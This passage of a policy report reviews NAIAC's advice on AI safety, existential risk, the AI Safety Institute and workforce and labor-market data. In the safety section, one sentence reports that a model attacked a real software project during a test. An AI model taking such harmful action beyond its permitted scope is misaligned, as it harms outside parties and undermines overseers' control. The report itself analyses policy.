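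The committee also suggested a long list of tasks, including methods for auditing AI, standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and test environments where companies could share information about failures. One item on the list was an "AI observatory" with full-time staff and a rotating group of experts, who would measure progress in AI and inform policy. A footnote cites AIRIO, the observatory proposed in the year-one report.

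NAIAC was too generous when it stated in its year-two report that the White House had implemented this recommendation. The institute already existed when the committee made the recommendation, and it never received funding on the scale of the committee's examples.

### Existential risk and the meaning of safety

NAIAC's *On AI and Existential Risk* (2023), a two-sentence statement issued in October, warned that arguments about existential risk should not distract from AI's existing risks or crowd out discussion of its benefits. In August the committee had heard from Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two leading computer scientists who take the risk of losing control of AI very seriously.

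The statement did not deny that AI could cause a catastrophe. NAIAC's *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (2023), published the same month, covers catastrophic risks as well as misuse and ways around safety measures. The ALRT paper also refers to existential threats to national security. Neither the statement nor the findings can be attributed to Krishnan personally, though he had mentioned chemical and biological weapons in his testimony as dangers ALRT should handle.

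People who prioritize catastrophic risk can object that the warning is one-sided because it omits the possibility that present problems might crowd out preparation for much larger ones. They can add that incident reporting relies on learning from failures, which helps little if the first serious failure is irreversible. People who prioritize present harms would reply that biased hiring tools and wrongful arrests already hurt people, and that talk of extinction makes it easier for companies to avoid responsibility for these harms.

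NAIAC returned to this argument in *AI Safety* (2024), after hearing 15 experts on 5 March 2024. It said safety should be defined broadly, to cover weak and powerful systems, near-term and long-term risks, and technical faults as well as the institutions around a system. A self-driving car that fails to recognize pedestrians with darker skin is unsafe because it makes an error, but a language model that writes convincing scam emails can be dangerous even when it works as designed.

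The paper also found that the science of AI safety was immature. Safety made up about 2% of AI research worldwide, and 86% of generative AI evaluations covered only what systems could do, not their effects on users and society. The committee asked for substantial funding for both technical and social research, and advised the AI Safety Institute not to concentrate on a single type of risk. The paper credits the same six members as the data transparency paper, and Krishnan is not among them. A quorum of the committee approved it.

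Both camps had reason to be dissatisfied. The committee told the institute to cover everything but not what to do first, a serious omission for an office with about $10 million. The paper also called the evidence for catastrophic risk "largely speculative", citing Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown. That description was reasonable in 2024 but is harder to defend now that a model has attacked a real software project during a test. The attack was far from a catastrophe, but it was direct evidence of a model taking harmful action on the open internet.

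### Advice to the new administration

In its January 2025 draft report to the Trump administration, NAIAC presented safety as a way to help American business. It argued that without trusted benchmarks, investors and customers would lack confidence and the AI market would struggle. The committee asked the administration to publish guidelines for testing the security of models, formally authorize the AI Safety Institute, and significantly increase its budget.

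The draft revived the idea of AI Lead Response Teams, this time as a global network, even though the United States had never set up its own. It repeated the proposals to spread the AI RMF abroad and create a multilateral research institute. It also proposed a shared system to evaluate AI models for federal agencies, based on FedRAMP, the program that checks the security of cloud services, and a White House task force on AI-enabled scams, blackmail and stalking.

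The draft does not identify who wrote each part. The response teams clearly come from Krishnan's 2023 proposal, but he may not have written the new version.

The institute's future was already uncertain by then. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) defended it that March, arguing much as the committee had that poorly tested models would scare away customers. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI still tests models and works with companies on voluntary standards, but its priorities are national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and assessing foreign AI systems. The government therefore kept a testing body inside NIST, as the committee had wanted, but with a much narrower idea of safety than the committee had recommended in 2024.

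## Workforce proposals and the case for better labor-market data

The committee's first advice on jobs was to collect better data about them. In its year-one report, NAIAC cited an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that technology could automate at least a third of the work in about 60% of jobs by 2030. Such estimates don't predict how employers will use the technology. To see what is happening to jobs, officials rely on the federal Workforce and Labor Market Information system, which the Labor Department's Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) develops with state offices. The committee thought the system gave a useful national picture but was too slow and too coarse to help a particular worker or town. The chapter came from the workforce working group, which did not include Krishnan.

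### What the surveys miss

Each of the main BLS surveys lacks something that matters for tracking AI:

| Survey | What it measures | Weakness for tracking AI |
|---|---|---|
| Current Population Survey | Work, age and occupation in about 60,000 households, monthly | Few people in any one occupation or town |
| Current Employment Statistics | Jobs, hours and pay at employers, monthly | Covers industries, not occupations or ages |
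| Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey | Openings, hires, quits and layoffs, monthly | Covers industries, not occupations |
| Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics | Jobs and wages by occupation and area, yearly | Combines three years of answers, which hides sudden changes |

The first survey reaches about one US household in 2,200. If 100,000 people aged 22 to 25 worked in an occupation, the sample would include roughly 45 of them in a given month. A 19% fall in their number would mean about nine fewer people in the sample, which could easily be chance. Analysts can combine several months for a bigger sample, but then they learn about the change later.

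The committee wanted real-time data detailed enough to draw conclusions about a state, region or local area. It also wanted the Labor Department to study gig workers more closely, including their health and how technology affects them. The department would also publish the likely effects of AI and the skills that displaced workers should learn. The committee favored a "skills-based" job market, in which employers judge people by their abilities rather than their degrees. With good data, for example, a laid-off insurance clerk might learn that billing jobs at local hospitals require most of the same skills.

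To pay for this work, the committee urged the department to keep asking for strong budgets, with extra money for the states' computer systems. The BLS had requested $673.4 million for fiscal year 2023, about 15% more than the $587 million it had been getting. The committee also wanted any new data to be covered by the Census Bureau's privacy rules, which allow officials to use the information only for statistics and bar them from publishing anything that identifies a person or a business.

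The plan's biggest gap is that the committee did not ask for data on which employers use AI. Without that data, researchers have to guess from a person's occupation whether AI has affected the job, a limitation that mattered a great deal in 2026.

### Staffing the government

Most of the year-one workforce chapter is about the government's own staff. Federal salaries can't compete with private-sector pay, and hiring and security clearances take a long time. In 2021, one agency told Congress's audit office that it had more than 2,000 open positions requiring digital skills.

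The most ambitious remedy was a United States Digital Service Academy, a degree-granting university modeled on the military academies. The National Security Commission on AI had proposed it earlier. Students would work in government for five years in return for their education. The first class would have 500 students, and even four classes of that size would not have filled the vacancies at that one agency. It would also have taken years for anyone to graduate. The committee therefore also proposed an agreement with existing colleges, which would train several times as many people on similar terms.

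To get results faster, the members wanted to expand programs that bring technologists into government for short periods, such as 18F and the U.S. Digital Service. They also suggested a civilian reserve whose members would work for an agency for up to 38 days a year. Existing staff would get AI courses and new career paths, including jobs for AI ethicists.

The last proposal was to make immigration easier for technology workers. NAIAC reported that about 66% of people earning AI degrees in the United States came from abroad. Many struggled to stay, because the country caps H-1B work visas at 85,000 a year, including 20,000 for people with graduate degrees, and Indian applicants can wait decades for permanent residence. The committee didn't say which caps or quotas to change.

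The government has since moved in the opposite direction on some of these proposals. The Trump administration closed 18F in March 2025 and turned the U.S. Digital Service into the home of the Department of Government Efficiency. That September it imposed a $100,000 payment on many new H-1B petitions. But in December 2025 it announced the US Tech Force, which was to place about 1,000 technologists in agencies, mostly for two years. This is close to the committee's idea of short-term service. There is no sign that the government has set up the proposed academy.

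### Second chances and later careers

In October 2023 the committee turned from the government's staff to workers in general. It adopted "Second Chance Skills and Opportunity Moonshot", which was meant for adults who need another chance to gain skills and find good work. According to NAIAC's summary, the members relied on evidence that generative AI helps average performers most in tasks such as writing, and may bring them close to the best. They hoped that this help, combined with skills-based hiring and "stackable" credentials (short qualifications that add up to a larger one), would open up better jobs, and they called for a large national effort, or "moonshot", to achieve this.

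The argument is weak because better output doesn't necessarily lead to better careers for the people the committee wanted to help. A worker who writes better with AI is more useful, but so is everyone else with the same tool, and an employer may decide that it needs fewer writers.

NAIAC's *National Campaign on Lifelong AI Career Success* (November 2023) deals with older workers, especially veterans, military spouses and caregivers. Older workers make up a disproportionate share of the long-term unemployed, and employers often assume they can't learn new skills. Military spouses have trouble keeping professional certifications, and caregivers have trouble returning after years away from work. The proposed campaign would challenge employers' assumptions about older workers, promote their value, tell them about help with changing careers, and get employers to make measurable commitments on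 hiring, mentoring and training.

This was mostly a publicity campaign. The committee set no budget or targets, and did not say how anyone would measure the employers' commitments. Older workers face real barriers, but AI doesn't seem to have been the main cause so far. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in 2025 that employment in occupations highly exposed to AI had fallen for workers in their early 20s but grown for those aged 30 and over.

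### AI literacy

The other November paper, NAIAC's *Enhancing AI Literacy for the United States of America* (2023), was aimed at almost everyone but gave priority to students, workers, underrepresented communities and adults whose jobs AI is most likely to displace. The committee defined AI literacy as a basic understanding of AI's benefits, risks and opportunities and of how it affects daily life. People should be able to recognize when they are dealing with AI, but they would not need to know how to build it.

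The committee proposed a national AI literacy campaign run by government, companies and nonprofits, with local groups designing their own programs. Schools and colleges would teach AI literacy, and professional associations for doctors, lawyers and social workers would add it to licensing and continuing education. Unions would ask for AI training when negotiating contracts. Libraries, museums and broadcasters would reach people outside formal education, partly offline, because about 20% of households had no home internet access.

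The members knew that companies might use such a campaign to advertise, so they asked for courses not tied to any product. They designed the funding less carefully. They modeled an AI Literacy Fund on the Universal Service Fund, which subsidizes phone and internet service, but AI companies would have contributed voluntarily, whereas telecom companies have to pay into the Universal Service Fund. The committee mentioned new revenue from Congress only as an alternative.

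The government has acted more on AI literacy than on most of the committee's other workforce ideas. In April 2025 President Trump signed an order on AI education for young people and set up a White House task force, and that August the Labor Department encouraged states to spend federal training money on AI skills. Neither measure is the broad public campaign the committee described, and they may not have come from its advice.

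### Transitions for workers

By early 2024 the workforce group had begun to doubt that training was enough. NAIAC's *Meeting Minutes* (2024) record the group's plan to shift its focus from training in AI tools to a "just transition", a term unions first used for helping workers who lose their jobs because of environmental policy. The group also planned to work on worker protections and new kinds of education after high school.

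Trooper Sanders of the nonprofit Benefits Data Trust and Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO led the group, which held two panels on the subject in August and September 2024. The speakers came from the job site Indeed, the Burning Glass Institute (which studies labor-market data), the Department of Veterans Affairs and several policy groups. The aim was to help workers whose jobs AI would change or remove. NAIAC's *Agenda* (2024) for the first panel gives the goal as dignified work that helps people's careers and lets them move between jobs.

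The resulting proceedings went to the committee in October. NIST classifies them as non-decisional and provides copies only on request, so they did little to publicize the idea.

In NAIAC's January 2025 draft for the Trump administration, the two main workforce proposals were about coordination rather than labor-market data. One was a summit of federal, state and local governments on AI and prosperity, and the other was a joint strategy among agencies for people whom AI has displaced or may displace. NAIAC also suggested a "GI Bill" for AI skills, after the law that paid for veterans' education.

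### Krishnan and the measurement of work

Krishnan's role as co-chair of the AI Futures group was closer to the question of labor-market data, since the group planned to publish on AI and the economy. The workforce group had a related plan for new measures of what people produce when they work with AI, which existing statistics measure poorly. If an accountant uses AI to finish a day's work in an hour and charges less for it, the recorded value of the work may fall even though the client gets the same service.

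Neither plan seems to have led to a paper, since NIST's archive lists no title on either subject.

Krishnan's university was working on similar questions, and in October 2024 its Block Center and Heinz College held a conference on automation and careers. Carnegie Mellon University's *Workforce Resilience in a Changing Technological Landscape* (2024) focuses mainly on how workers who have already invested heavily in their skills can keep doing well as technology changes. The conference shows that the subject mattered to the institutions Krishnan led, but it is weak evidence of his own views on retraining or labor statistics.

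### What better data could settle

The 2026 studies of young workers are a good test of the committee's case for better data because they seem to disagree. In August, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed US jobs, those in which AI could do much of the work, was 19% below that of their peers. Their paper, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, did not find a general loss of jobs.

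Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. The Banque de France found in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but found no clear fall in the total number of employees.

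Part of the disagreement is about what to count. A company that stops hiring graduates but keeps its existing staff will soon have fewer young employees, while its total headcount hardly changes. All three results could therefore be correct. Better data could also show where the missing young workers went. Suppose two groups of occupations each employ 100 young people, and ten who would have joined the exposed group take jobs in the other instead. The exposed group now has 90 and the other has 110, a gap of 18%, though nobody is out of work. If the ten were unemployed, the gap would be only 10%, but the harm would be much greater. Unlike a monthly count by occupation, records that follow people from job to job would distinguish the two cases.

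The cause is harder to establish. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic began to cut back. Many of their jobs are also highly exposed to AI. In their 2025 study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from the payroll company ADP to compare workers within the same companies, which helps to rule out differences in how well companies were doing as the explanation. The comparison doesn't rule out other reasons companies may have had to cut junior programmers in particular.

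Data on which companies use AI, and when they started, would help more than faster surveys alone. Researchers could then check whether hiring of young programmers fell first at the companies that adopted AI first. That would not be conclusive, because early adopters may differ from other companies in ways that also affect hiring. The Canadian result suggests something besides AI is hurting young workers, but AI could still be making their situation worse in jobs exposed to it.

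The Upjohn Institute's *Preparing workers for AI* cites a study in which 82% of workers said their organizations had not offered training in AI tools, but warns that training proposals need rigorous tests of whether they are worth the cost. People who sign up for a course may be more motivated than those who don't, so they might have found better jobs anyway. A fair test would assign places by lottery when a course has too many applicants, then compare the earnings of those who got places with the earnings of those who didn't over several years. Good wage records would make such a test much cheaper, but they would not replace the lottery.

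### Federal action on labor data

The government has taken up some of the committee's ideas on data. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told the Labor Department to create an AI Workforce Research Hub to study AI's effects on jobs. It also asked the BLS, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis to study those effects with data they already collect. This is a modest step, since the committee had complained that the existing data were not good enough. But the Census Bureau has regularly asked businesses about their use of AI since September 2023, which provides some of the information missing from the committee's plan.

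According to a hearing transcript from Rev, a bipartisan group of senators has been working on the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which would direct the Labor Department to gather and analyze data on how AI affects the labor market, including layoffs and moves between jobs. Blad (2026) reported in Education Week that in March 2026 a Bipartisan Policy Center commission was still asking the federal government to collect data and better coordinate its workforce strategy.

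The committee wanted both detailed local data and Census-style confidentiality, but these goals conflict in small places, where a figure for one occupation may describe only a few people. *A Future That Works*, a set of proposals from the workforce nonprofit JFF, describes federal data as deep and detailed but "fragmented and highly restricted". Agencies can give approved researchers access to unpublished records, but this does little for a job seeker who wants to know what local employers need.

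Better data also won't settle how much help workers should get in the meantime. Speakers at a July 2026 panel disagreed sharply about how urgent the threat to jobs was but agreed that the public systems meant to support workers through the change were weakening, according to Broadband Breakfast's *How to Prepare Workers for Artificial Intelligence Disruption as Safety Nets Erode* (2026).
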